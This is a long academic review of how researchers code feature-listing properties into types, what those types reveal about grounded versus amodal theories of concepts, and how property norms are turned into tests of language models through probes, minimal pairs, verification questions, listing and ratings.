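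Recchia and Jones reported agreement of 0.78 between coders, while Bolognesi and colleagues later reported 0.36 for the same scheme. Recchia and Jones's two coders had worked through several rounds together, so shared habits probably explain some of their agreement. They had also merged or dropped types on which they kept disagreeing. One was for members of the same category, because they couldn't settle whether *spoon* is another utensil like *bowl* or just an object that goes with it. They also left out functions, although people list them often. Recchia and Jones acknowledge that they chose reliability over completeness.

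Harpaintner and colleagues reported that two coders they had trained, who didn't know the study's purpose, agreed on 76.79% of the properties. They gave no kappa, but the shares of the four main types allow a rough estimate. Sensorimotor properties made up 34%, internal states and emotions 33%, verbal associations 26% and social constellations 8%. Squaring and summing these shares gives a chance agreement of about 0.29 and a kappa of about 0.67, which would be just about acceptable by the usual standard.

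Coders' professional backgrounds may also matter. In *A Japanese LDA model for automatic clustering analysis*, a speech therapist and a psycholinguist grouped the words that people produced in a verbal fluency test, and their average kappa was 0.37.

### Language models as coders

A test of many models can produce more answers than people could reasonably sort by hand. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models two property listing tasks with abstract words. One task, which followed Harpaintner and colleagues, produced roughly 245,000 properties. After checking several candidates against human codes, they used two of the same 21 models to sort the answers.

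For the Harpaintner task, an expert first coded 2,077 properties that language models had produced. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model chosen as the coder, agreed with the expert on 67.2% of them (kappa 0.51). The other task followed a 2024 study of emotion words by Kelly and colleagues. For that task, people had coded nearly 50,000 human answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with 69.3% of those codes (kappa 0.58).

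Chlapanis and colleagues describe the model's sorting as comparable to that of human coders or better. This is right for the Kelly task, since the two human coders in the original study agreed on only 64.25% of properties (kappa 0.52). On the Harpaintner task, the model was almost ten percentage points below the 76.8% that human coders reached, though those coders were sorting people's answers rather than models'.

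Coders with similar overall agreement can also differ widely on individual types. GPT-5 mini, another candidate, agreed with the expert 64.2% of the time, almost as often as Flash-Lite. It recognised 87.5% of the sensorimotor properties but only 48.6% of the verbal associations, while Flash-Lite recognised about two thirds of each. The main finding of *The Grounding Gap* is that models list too many verbal associations and too few internal states, so using GPT-5 mini as the coder could have made the gap look smaller.

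Chlapanis and colleagues therefore checked how much the choice of coder affected their results. They recoded by hand the answers of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The average correlation between these models and people differed by 0.014 between the two codings, with an uncertainty of 0.019, and no type's share of the answers changed by more than 2.3 percentage points. Although the original coder disagrees with an expert on a third of the properties, the totals would hardly change if it mistook about as many verbal associations for sensorimotor properties as the reverse.

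This is good evidence that Flash-Lite didn't create the gap, but it doesn't check the coding of people's answers. Harpaintner's two coders did that coding years earlier, in German. If they distinguished verbal associations from internal states differently than the people who recoded the models' answers did, the recoding wouldn't reveal it. It would be safest to have the same coders, human or machine, sort both sets of answers without knowing which set came from people.

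Model coders also tend to do badly where people disagree and there is no clear standard to match. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* reports that the models' average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 0.57 for singing, on which people agreed well, and 0.31 for the two features on which people agreed least.

Validation can also make coding look more reliable than it is. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) repeatedly revised its instructions to GPT-4o until the model's codes agreed well with a set of human codes. Agreement on the examples used for the revisions tends to be higher than agreement on new ones, so Bolognesi and colleagues sensibly used new properties in each round.

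### What coding errors do to a comparison

When the same coder sorts people's properties and a model's, and makes the same kinds of error on both, the errors make the overall shares look more alike. Suppose 30% of people's properties and 10% of the model's are truly introspective. The coder recognises three quarters of the introspective properties and wrongly calls 10% of the others introspective. The coder will report 29.5% for people (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.10) and 16.5% for the model (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.10), which shrinks the true difference of 20 points to 13.

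If different coders sort the human and model answers, their errors can create a difference where none exists. For example, if introspective properties truly make up 30% of both sets, but the model's answers go to a stricter coder who recognises 60% of introspective properties and mislabels 5% of the others as introspective, the model's reported share will be 21.5%. The model would then seem to produce fewer introspective properties than people do.

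Errors also weaken correlations across words. In *The Grounding Gap*, no model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37 on the Harpaintner task. Random errors alone are unlikely to explain this, because each model's profile for a word averages about 40 answers, which cancels out many of those errors. Averaging wouldn't remove a consistent difference between two teams of coders. The human ceiling of 0.97 on that task accounts for differences between participants but not between teams of coders, so a ceiling that included both would be lower.

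If coders are less consistent about abstract words such as *provider* than about concrete words such as *apple*, a model could match people less well on abstract words for that reason alone. Confusion between introspective and situational properties matters more than its frequency suggests, because theories of abstract concepts give both feelings and situations an important role. A single kappa for a whole dataset can be high even if coders often disagree about which of these two types a property belongs to, so it would help if researchers reported agreement for each type.

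### Can coders agree on a bad scheme?

Coders can easily sort properties into types reliably, but their agreement doesn't show that the types are informative. If they sorted properties by first letter, they would agree almost perfectly and learn nothing about concepts. Artstein and Poesio compare coders to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong.

Under the rules that Bolognesi and colleagues wrote, "death", for *bullet*, is introspective, because a bullet causes death and the scheme counts causal links as mental operations. But "deadly", for *cigarette*, is a property of the entity. Coders who follow the rules will agree on both answers, but it's hard to believe that people draw on different kinds of knowledge to say that bullets and cigarettes kill. The final scheme lists "treat", for *ice cream*, as an example of a broader category. This settles the dispute between coders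 but doesn't show whether the participant meant to classify ice cream or to praise it.

Agreement among language models doesn't prove that their coding is correct either. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), three models from different families coded the reasons readers gave for their literary judgements. The models' kappa was 0.48 on remarks about voice and naturalness, against 0.34 for human coders, and 0.47 on remarks about novelty, against 0.27. The models may have applied the categories better, or they may have learned the same habits from similar training text.

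Poor agreement counts against a scheme, since coders who contradict each other can't all be right. If coders agree, it is worth testing whether the types correspond to real differences in what people know. That test needs evidence from outside the coding, such as whether the types predict how quickly people recognise words or which knowledge patients lose after brain damage.

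## What do the types show about human concepts?

Researchers usually sort properties into types to test a theory about how people think. In the dispute behind much of this work, some psychologists hold that a person who thinks about apples partly re-creates the experience of seeing, holding and eating one. Others hold that the person uses stored symbols that resemble an apple no more than the word "apple" does. The two accounts predict differences in which properties people will list and in what order.

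### Simulation and amodal symbols

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) describes both accounts and defends the first. When someone sees a car, neurons in the visual system respond to its shape and colour, and neighbouring neurons record part of the pattern. Later, when no car is in sight, those neighbouring neurons can reactivate part of the pattern, which Barsalou calls a simulation. Other brain systems do the same for sounds, movements and feelings. Simulations resemble mental images, but a person need not be aware of them, and they are never complete.

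On the rival account, the brain translates what it perceives into a separate code and then thinks in that code alone. Its symbols are called amodal because they belong to no particular sense. They are also arbitrary. The word "blue" is no more like "green" than like "red", and the same would be true of the amodal symbols for the three colours.

Psychologists who favour amodal symbols often write them down as lists of properties, such as "seat", "back" and "legs" for a chair. Feature norms look very similar, but this doesn't show that concepts are amodal, because people have to answer in words however their minds represent concepts.

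Barsalou grants that amodal symbols work well for distinguishing a kind of thing from a single example of it, combining ideas into new thoughts and drawing inferences. Programmers can also write them into a computer. His main objection is that nobody has explained how the symbols get their meaning, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. If each symbol is defined only by other symbols, nothing connects the symbol for a chair to actual chairs.

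### Roots and rolled-up lawns

If people describe a thing by imagining it, they should mention the parts they can see in the image more often than the hidden ones. Wu and Barsalou tested this in the three experiments of *Perceptual simulation in conceptual combination*. Participants said aloud the properties of objects named by a noun or by a longer phrase, and some of the phrases described the object with normally hidden parts exposed. For example, Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues report in *Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems* (2003) that people mentioned roots more often for "rolled-up lawn" than for "lawn". A lawn has roots in both cases, but someone who imagines it rolled up can see them.

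Memories of particular objects, such as rolls of turf that people had seen, can't fully explain the effect, because it also occurred with unfamiliar phrases. Wu and Barsalou report that their experiments also ruled out the possibility that people had learned a rule that goes with the word "rolled-up", such as "mention what is underneath".

Wu and Barsalou also varied the instructions. One group simply listed properties, a second formed a mental image and described it, and a third gave word associations. The first two groups produced the same distribution of property types, but the third group's differed. Wu and Barsalou concluded that people who simply list properties are doing something close to describing an image.

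This second result is weaker than the first. Two groups can give the same share of entity properties and still name different ones. A person told to describe an image of a lawn may also just report what they know about how lawns look, which is a sensible way to answer the ordinary question too. The hidden parts are better evidence because the simulation account predicted a specific difference between "lawn" and "rolled-up lawn" that isn't obvious without it.

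Wu and Barsalou's participants also often mentioned settings, although they were asked only about objects. Frassinelli and Lenci report that about 26% of those participants' properties were situational, compared with 29% for their own participants. Both figures count an object's function as part of the situation. Functions made up 47% of the situational properties that Frassinelli and Lenci analysed by narrower type, so excluding them would lower the share from 29% to roughly 15%. That is still a large share, and it covers properties such as trees for apples, kitchens for knives and riders for horses.

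### Does the setting change the list?

The simulation account also predicts that people will list different properties when they have different settings in mind. Frassinelli and Lenci tested this with eight concepts (apple, banana, bear, horse, bike, car, hammer and knife) and two common settings for each. Some participants read a sentence describing the setting, such as an apple ripening on a tree or a man buying one at a market. Others saw a photograph of the setting, and others saw only the word. The 125 participants, all English speakers, saw each concept once and wrote up to ten properties for it.

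People listed roughly the same number of properties with or without a setting. Frassinelli and Lenci then compared the lists for the two settings and calculated how much of each property type appeared in both.

| Class | Found in both settings | Some of the narrower types |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | 80% | broader categories 92%; narrower categories 43% |
| Entity | 80% | outer surfaces 85%; behaviours 61% |
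| Situational | 65% | origins 90%; functions 75%; locations 56%; associated objects 42% |
| Introspective | 46% | evaluations 62%; contingencies 38% |

Frassinelli and Lenci take the figures as support for Barsalou's 1982 proposal that a concept has a stable core along with other properties that come to mind only in particular contexts. An apple, for example, is a fruit and is red in any setting, but whether it goes well with cinnamon comes to mind only in some. The narrower types complicate this. "Grows on trees" is situational in their scheme but was about as stable as any entity property, while particular varieties, such as Granny Smith, are taxonomic but changed with the setting more often than not.

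Each person saw each concept only once, so a different group of about 25 people answered for each setting. Even if the setting had no effect, the two groups' lists would differ somewhat by chance, especially for rare properties. Suppose each person has a 4% chance of writing a certain property, whatever the setting. The chance that at least one person in a group of 25 writes it is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64%. It will then appear in both groups 41% of the time (0.64²) and in exactly one group 46% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.36). So when it appears at all, it will look "context dependent" more than half the time. A property that each person has a 20% chance of writing would look context dependent less than 1% of the time.

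Rare properties made up most of the context-dependent set. Only one person had written each of 85% of the properties in the set, while 47 people had written that a knife is sharp. Introspective properties may therefore have scored low partly because people word them in many different ways. To find out how much the setting itself contributed, Frassinelli and Lenci would have needed two groups who saw the same setting.

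Their comparison of pictures with sentences has a different weakness, which is that every participant did the sentences before the pictures. People gave an average of 2.66 situational properties per concept after a picture and 2.15 after a sentence. The pictures themselves may have prompted the extra properties, as a photograph of a market might suggest stalls and shoppers, but practice could also have contributed.

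### Words first, scenes later

Santos and colleagues doubted that everything on these lists comes from an imagined scene. In their first experiment, participants saw words such as "car", "bee", "throw" and "good" and had a few seconds to give the first other words that came to mind. They usually gave one to three. In the second experiment, participants had 15 seconds to say which characteristics are typically true of a thing, such as a dog.

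Lexical properties came earlier than the others in both experiments, and properties of objects and situations tended to come later. For "bee", for example, "hive" would come before "flowers" or "garden". The second experiment matters more for feature norms because its participants were trying to describe the thing, yet some still began with words related to its name.

These experiments are based on Barsalou and his colleagues' language and situated simulation theory. According to the theory, two processes begin when a person reads a word. The word quickly activates other words that often go with it. More slowly, it activates a simulation of the thing in a setting, and the person describes what is there. Because the two processes overlap, the theory predicts that the mix of answers will change gradually, with some lexical properties still appearing late.

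W. Kyle Simmons and colleagues looked for the two processes with a brain scanner in 2008. Participants silently listed properties in the scanner. A week later, they returned for two comparison tasks, thinking of associated words in one and imagining situations in the other. Brain activity early in property listing overlapped with activity during word association, and later activity overlapped with activity while imagining situations.

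The evidence from brain scans doesn't depend on how anyone coded the answers, so it gives an independent reason to think that coders are often right when they label an answer like "hive" as lexical. Santos and colleagues' claim that early properties "originate in language areas" is slightly too strong, because two tasks can activate the same area for different reasons and the scans can't trace any single answer to its source.

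The answers could also come in this order simply because some are easier to put into words, even if a single process produces them all. "Hive" is a short word that English speakers have often met next to "bee", while a garden full of flowers takes longer to describe.

The theory also implies that people can understand the same word shallowly or deeply. For emotional words, Abbassi and colleagues suggest that a person who reads "war" quickly may only connect it with other words, while a person who thinks about it for longer may re-create some of the fear or sadness. If so, experiments on emotional words could produce conflicting results simply because some give people more time than others.

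Links between words may do more than supply a quick first answer. They may also help people make judgements about meaning, which simulation was supposed to handle. Banks, Wingfield and Connell (2021) review evidence that people understand a new combination of two words faster if the words often occur together. The contexts in which a word appears also help to predict whether people will classify it as abstract or concrete.

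The theory implies that the mix of types in feature norms depends on how long people have and how many answers they give. A form with ten blank lines encourages people to continue after they run out of easy associations, and the counts then treat early and late answers alike. Cleaning also changes the mix. Frassinelli and Lenci removed "free associations" before coding, so their norms can't show how often a lexical process produced the answers.

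### What do people say about truth?

Abstract concepts such as truth are the hardest case for the simulation account, because people can't see what they refer to. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes how the account handles them. Suppose somebody says there is a cup on the table. The listener simulates a cup on a table, looks at the actual table, and notices that the two match. This sense of a match is also an experience, although it doesn't come through the eyes or ears. The concept of truth could be built from such experiences and the situations in which they occur.

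If that is right, people who list properties of *truth* should describe situations and mental states. Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings (2004) summarise in *Situating Abstract Concepts* a study that compared three abstract concepts (truth, freedom and invention) with three concrete ones (bird, car and sofa) and three in between (cooking, farming and carpeting). They coded the answers twice, once in small units and once in large ones.

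For all nine concepts, people described things, settings, events and mental states. The similarities were more striking than the differences, but people mentioned more objects, locations and behaviours for the concrete concepts, and more people, communication, institutions, beliefs and complex relations for the abstract ones. The intermediate concepts fell in the middle. Answers for the abstract concepts also had more layers. For example, a full description of truth might include a speaker, a listener, what the speaker claims, whether the listener believes it, and whether the claim matches the world.

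Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings call the study exploratory, and three abstract words are too few to represent abstract concepts in general. The result also does not show that people simulate anything when they think about truth. Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings argue only that simulation could represent what people listed, because people perceive those things when they are in the relevant situations. A psychologist who believes in amodal symbols could accept every finding and still hold that the brain stores "speaker" and "belief" as symbols.

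Harpaintner and colleagues used a much broader sample of 296 German nouns, and only about a quarter of the properties people listed for them were verbal associations. This counts against the idea that people understand abstract words only through other words, because if they did, most of the properties would presumably be verbal associations. But the types can't rule the idea out, because somebody who writes "hug" for *sympathy* may be recalling what a hug feels like, or may have come across the two words together many times.

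The largest study of this kind is less favourable to a strong version of the simulation account. In *Sensorimotor dominance in semantic feature listings* (2025), Pattullo, Matić Škorić and colleagues used the 4,436 concepts in Buchanan and colleagues' norms. They suspected that people who are asked about a word, even an abstract one, first look for something they can picture, so that *justice* brings up lawyers and courtrooms. If this bias were strong enough, the properties listed for *justice* would be about as concrete as those listed for *dog*.

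To check for bias, Pattullo and colleagues compared each concept's published concreteness rating with the average rating of its properties. The correlation was 0.83, so people mostly describe concrete things with concrete words and abstract things with abstract words. They acknowledge that this is the opposite of what a strong bias predicts.

They still see a weaker bias in the regression line that predicts how concrete a concept's properties are. They take the line's intercept, 2.78, as the value for the most abstract words, whose properties would then be more concrete than the words themselves. But they had rescaled the concepts' ratings to make zero the average concreteness, so the intercept is the prediction for an average word and gives no direct evidence about the most abstract ones. The instructions also asked for physical properties, functions and categories, which would encourage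 concrete answers anyway.

On average, people listed more properties for concrete concepts (a correlation of 0.39) and agreed slightly more about them (0.29). Both results fit the simulation account, since a dog is easier to picture than justice and most people would picture something similar. They also fit the simpler explanation that researchers designed the task for objects.

### Brain damage and blindness

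All the evidence so far comes from healthy, sighted people. Patients who lose knowledge of animals but still know about tools offer a different test, because a theory about types of knowledge should predict which concepts are impaired together.

Invented numbers can show how the sensory–functional theory works. Suppose a person knows eight sensory and two functional properties of a zebra, and four sensory and six functional properties of a hammer. If brain damage destroys three quarters of each one's sensory properties, the person is left with four properties of the zebra (2 + 2) and seven of the hammer (1 + 6). The person may be unable to tell a zebra from a horse but still know what to do with a hammer, even though the brain has no separate store for animals.

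Cree and McRae needed more types because patients' difficulties don't always follow the division between living and non-living things. Some patients who have trouble with animals also have trouble with musical instruments. People know instruments and many animals partly by sound, and a scheme that puts all the senses together wouldn't capture this similarity.

Barsalou takes such patients as evidence that concepts depend on the perceptual systems themselves. Damage to the visual system disrupts what people know about birds and other things that they recognise mainly by sight. Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton instead proposed that evolution has given the brain separate systems for animals and for plants, in which case the types of property don't cause the patients' deficits. Barsalou and colleagues accept that several mechanisms probably contribute, with the perceptual systems playing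 a major part.

The numbers in the zebra example also fit both accounts of concepts equally well. They require only that the brain stores sensory knowledge in one place, where a single injury can destroy much of it. That knowledge could consist of traces of seeing zebras or of amodal symbols for "striped" and "has a mane".

People born blind provide a more direct test, since they can't simulate seeing anything. In 2013, Alessandro Lenci and colleagues published feature norms from Italian speakers who were born blind. If one of these participants says that a banana is yellow, the knowledge must have come from language. A coder would still class "yellow" as a perceptual property, as for a sighted person, so the type describes what a property is about, not how the person learned it.

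Reaction times support the same conclusion. Sighted people respond faster to words for visible things than to abstract words, and people blind from an early age show the same advantage for words for things known only by sight. The simulation account attributes the advantage to the images that visible things call up, so it predicts that early-blind people would be as slow with these words as with abstract ones. At least some of what makes concrete words easy therefore doesn't depend on visual simulation.

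### Can amodal symbols explain the same results?

The best evidence for simulation comes from a task in which people read a concept and a property and say as fast as possible whether the property is true of the concept, rather than listing properties themselves. Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou, in *Verifying Different Modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs* (2003), reasoned that if people simulate the property, switching from one sense to another should take time, as it does in perception. People were faster to confirm that a blender is loud right after confirming that leaves rustle than right after confirming that cranberries are tart.

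Barsalou and colleagues describe several similar results. People take longer to confirm larger parts, as if they had to inspect more of an image. They are also faster to confirm that a pony has a mane after confirming it for a horse than after confirming it for a lion, whose mane looks different. If people used a single amodal symbol for "mane", the horse and the lion would help equally.

Someone who believes in amodal symbols can nevertheless find an explanation for most of the results in this field:

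| Finding | How amodal symbols could produce it |
|---|---|
| People mention roots more for a rolled-up lawn | They infer from stored facts that rolling up a lawn exposes its roots |
| Ordinary lists resemble descriptions of images | Both groups use the same stored facts about how things look |
| People mention settings that nobody asked about | The symbol for "apple" has links to the symbols for "tree" and "market" |
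| Lexical properties come first | Links between words are quicker to use than links between facts |
| Brain damage affects some kinds of thing more than others | The brain stores symbols for visual facts together, near the visual areas |
| Changing from one sense to another takes time | The brain files symbols by sense |
| A horse's mane helps with a pony's, and a lion's doesn't | There are separate symbols for different kinds of mane |

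Barsalou and colleagues concede that such explanations are possible but object that they are too easy, because a theory that can add a symbol or link whenever it needs one could explain any result, including the opposite of the one that occurred. They add that the simulation account predicted effects like the switching cost in advance, and the amodal account didn't. This is a good reason to take simulation more seriously, but it counts less against a particular amodal theory that specifies in advance how the brain organizes its symbols than against amodal theories in general.

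The simulation account has some of the same flexibility. Simulations can be unconscious, incomplete and biased, so if an expected effect does not appear, a defender can say that people simulated some other part of the thing. The two-process theory also allows the defender to say that people answered from word associations. That is probably true of many answers, but allowing for it makes the account harder to refute.

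A stronger test is to disrupt perception or movement and see whether this impairs people's use of related concepts. In several experiments, people whose hands or eyes were busy with another task found it harder to think about objects or actions that involve the same sensory or motor system. Other experiments have found no such effect. Many of these experiments also compare whole categories, such as living and non-living things, which can differ in ways other than how people experience them.

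The two accounts can also be combined. *Concepts as plug & play devices* proposes that a concept is a label held in working memory and connected to many specialised systems, including those for perception. The labels combine freely, like words in a sentence, and the combined thought then drives a simulation of the whole scene. This would let a person understand "rolled-up lawn" without having seen one, and then notice the roots when imagining it. It would also fit the findings on blind participants, who could use the same label as sighted people but with fewer connections to visual systems.

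Barsalou resists adding amodal symbols to simulations because he thinks simulations can do everything the symbols were meant to do, and that there is little direct evidence of such symbols in the brain. The results from blind people make the strictest form of that position harder to hold, since language evidently teaches them a lot about things they have never perceived. A list of properties can't show whether they hold that knowledge as amodal symbols, as links between words or as simulations in their other senses, because "is yellow" would get the same code in each case.

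## How is a set of property types turned into a test of a language model?

To test whether a language model has learned that cats have teeth, a researcher can look for the information in the model's embedding of "cat". They can also check whether the model gives "has teeth" a higher probability after "a cat" than after "a worm", ask it directly, or ask it to describe a cat and see whether it mentions teeth. To test broader kinds of knowledge, they can ask it to rate how strongly it relates cats to touch or emotion. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

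| Design | What goes in | What researchers score | Chance | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | the embedding of each concept | F1 on concepts the probe hasn't seen | roughly the share of concepts with the property | stored information |
| Sentence pairs | two sentences that differ only in the concept | how often the property is more probable after the right concept | 50% | judgement, inferred from probabilities |
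| Yes-or-no verification | a question about one concept and one property | d′, which compares correct and mistaken yes answers | 0 | explicit judgement |
| Free listing | a concept and an instruction to list properties | correlation with people's share of each property type | 0 | spontaneous production |
| Rating | a concept and a named dimension | correlation with people's ratings | 0 | explicit judgement |

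In the first three designs, each property gets its own score, and researchers average the scores within each type, such as perceptual or functional. In free listing, coders sort the model's answers into types. In rating, fixed dimensions replace the types.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on a model's embeddings. Training changes only the probe, not the model. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) trained a separate probe for each property. The probe for "has teeth" multiplies each number in a concept's embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the concept has teeth. The researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the concepts and tested them on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every concept.

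Most properties are true of few concepts, which makes plain accuracy a poor score. If 10% of concepts have a property, a probe that always answers no is right 90% of the time. F1 avoids this by combining precision (the share of the probe's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of the concepts with the property that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

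Suppose 100 of 1,000 concepts have a property. A guesser that knows only this frequency picks 100 concepts at random and gets about ten right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.10. If a probe picks 100 concepts and gets 60 right, its F1 is 0.60. Oneata and colleagues subtract the guesser's F1 from the probe's and call the difference selectivity, which here is 0.50. In their data, probes on Gemma, a small language model from Google, averaged an F1 of 0.61 and a selectivity of 0.50.

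The subtraction matters for comparing types because properties of some types are more widely shared among concepts than others. According to *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (2020), the average perceptual property in the CSLB norms belongs to about six concepts and the average non-perceptual one to about three. Guessing by frequency would therefore produce a higher F1 on the perceptual properties.

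A selectivity above zero is easy to reach. In the example, a probe that answered yes to everything would have a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.18 and a selectivity of 0.08. Oneata and colleagues also trained probes on an image model with random weights, and these reached a selectivity of 0.15. A trained model's score is evidence that it learned something only if it is higher than that.

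The term "selectivity" comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the embedding, so they also trained the same kind of probe to predict a random label given to each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random labels. For identifying parts of speech, a simple probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, which suggests that the extra layer mostly helped it memorise labels.

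Memorising random labels helps a probe only if the same words appear in training and testing. Oneata and colleagues tested their probes on new concepts, where a probe trained on random labels could only guess from how often each label occurred, so their simpler baseline serves the same purpose. Random labels are also an imperfect control, since a probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5% on them even though the paper's other checks suggested that it was the most selective of those compared.

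A probe with high selectivity may have found a different property that belongs to nearly the same concepts, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the embedding encodes the property being tested. Only foods taste sweet and only animals eat grass, so a probe for "tastes sweet" will score well if it has only learned to recognise food, as will a probe for "eats grass" that has only learned to recognise animals. If two properties belong to exactly the same concepts in a dataset, as "is an animal" and "can breathe" may, their probes get identical labels and no score can distinguish the two properties.

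### Which embedding of "cat"?

Because a modern language model computes a word's embedding afresh for each sentence, the researcher has to choose which one to test. The model also works in a series of steps called layers, each with its own version of the embedding. Oneata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write ten short sentences about each concept, ran them through the model they were testing, and averaged the embeddings of the word. How they did this had a large effect on Gemma's score:

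| Source of the embedding | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Word alone, before the first layer | 0.19 |
| The same, with a space in front of the word | 0.33 |
| Ten sentences, first layer | 0.37 |
| Ten sentences, last layer | 0.45 |
| Ten sentences, last layer, final piece of the word only | 0.49 |
| Ten sentences, average of the upper layers, final piece only | 0.50 |

The space matters because Gemma breaks rare words into pieces, and it breaks "aardvark" differently without a space before it. The final piece works best because Gemma processes text from left to right and hasn't covered the whole word until it reaches "vark".

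The first and last rows differ by more than the best and worst trained models in the study do. A low probe score may therefore mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. The best place also varies between models. DeBERTa, another language model, scored 0.46 with its lower layers and 0.31 with its last layer.

The sentences could also reveal the answer, since a sentence about lemons may well mention that they are sour. To check, Oneata and colleagues told GPT-4o to write sentences that avoid the concept's known properties. With fifty sentences per concept, selectivity fell only from 0.444 to 0.438, so such hints explain very little of it.

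Averaging a word's embeddings over many sentences also blends its senses. For example, it blends the hose that waters a garden with the hose that people wear, which the McRae norms treat as separate concepts. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* describes an alternative that takes up to 200 occurrences of a word from a large collection of British English and sorts their embeddings into five clusters, roughly one per usage. One way of using the clusters in training creates a different problem, because it pairs all five with the same list of properties, including clusters for senses that the participants didn't have in mind.

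### Comparing two sentences

Researchers can avoid training anything by using the probabilities that a model assigns to text. For the test set *COMPS*, short for "conceptual minimal pair sentences", Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) wrote 49,280 pairs such as "A dog can bark" and "A cat can bark". The model is correct if the property is more probable after the right concept:

log p(can bark | A dog) > log p(can bark | A cat)

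If "can bark" has a probability of 0.002 after "A dog" and 0.0001 after "A cat", the natural logarithms are −6.2 and −9.2, and the model gets the pair right. The size of the gap doesn't affect the score.

Scoring only the words after the concept is sensible because "dog" is a much more common word than "walrus", which gives a whole sentence about dogs an advantage whether or not it is true. Both sentences in a pair also end with the same phrase, so a long or unusual phrase lowers both probabilities.

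Misra and colleagues argue that such pairs are more precise than probes because the property appears in the sentence. A researcher can test "can breathe" and "is an animal" separately, even if the same concepts have both properties. But a model learns its probabilities from what people write, and people seldom write that cats have teeth. The model may also have learned only that "dog" and "bark" often occur together, so Misra and colleagues added harder versions with invented words.

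*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) describes a design that varies the property instead, as in "The cucumber is cool" and the same sentence with an alternative property. It compares the model's preference with a human value from the McRae norms, calculated as the production frequency of the first property divided by the total for both, with a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. People rarely list both properties for the same concept, so most of the human values are close to 0 or 1, while the models' values are spread more evenly. Sparse counts in the norms could produce this difference even if people's beliefs were as graded as the models' preferences.

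A researcher can also leave a blank in a sentence, as in "Most strawberries are ___". Many words could correctly fill it, so Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Obvious*, ranked a fixed list of candidates by probability. For the McRae norms, they used 209 adjectives. A model did well if it ranked the adjectives listed for strawberries above those listed only for other nouns. A random ranking put a correct adjective first for only 1% of nouns.

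### Asking yes or no

Verification questions ask a model directly whether a concept has a given property. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) had models answer such questions with "True" or "False" and compared the answers with those of at least five people for each concept-property pair.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models are biased towards answering yes and others towards no. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that five models favoured no, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Researchers can try to correct for this bias by asking a model a question with no content and measuring how strongly it favours yes or no.

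Suresh and colleagues instead used a score that separates knowledge from this tendency:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true pairs to which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false pairs to which it answers yes. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that answers yes 80% of the time regardless of the question has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.80, so its d′ is 0. A model with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6.

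People gave conflicting answers to about 40% of the pairs, so Suresh and colleagues scored the models only on the 6,122 pairs on which everyone agreed. This makes the answer key more trustworthy but leaves out the hardest cases. The wording of the question also affects which properties count as true. Suresh and colleagues told their human participants to accept any property that is sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog, whereas Oneata and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a property was a "common trait".

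### Listing and rating

In free listing, the model has to produce the properties itself, whereas in a verification task the researcher supplies them. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 five times to list the features of each concept, with a setting that made its answers vary. They then split and merged the answers much as researchers do with people's, so that "a tiger is covered in stripes" became "has stripes". Researchers can compare the properties in such lists or only their types.

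Chlapanis and colleagues compared the types. On the Harpaintner task, with its four main types, each model listed four properties per word in each of ten runs. If 12 of a model's 40 answers to *sympathy* are internal states, that type's share is 0.30. The researchers correlated the model's shares with people's across all 293 words, separately for each type, and averaged the four correlations:

mean r = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

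This score reflects whether a model uses a type for the same words as people do. A model could list twice as many verbal associations as people for every word and still have a correlation of 1 on that type, so researchers also need to compare the overall share of each type. Ten runs of one model aren't equivalent to ten participants, because all ten come from the same training.

The lower reference for a model's score is chance, a correlation of 0, and the upper reference is the human ceiling. Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the ceiling for their second listing task by splitting the participants into two groups and correlating the groups' answers. For the Harpaintner words, they had only totals per word, so they estimated the ceiling with a formula. On the second task, the formula's estimate was within 0.01 of the direct calculation.

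The rating design removes the need for coders. Chlapanis and colleagues had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality, by scoring the statement "I relate this word to [X]" from 1 to 7. They correlated the models' ratings with people's on each dimension and averaged the correlations. Rating and listing can give different results for the same concept, since a model might rate *sympathy* high on emotion but never mention a feeling when it lists properties.

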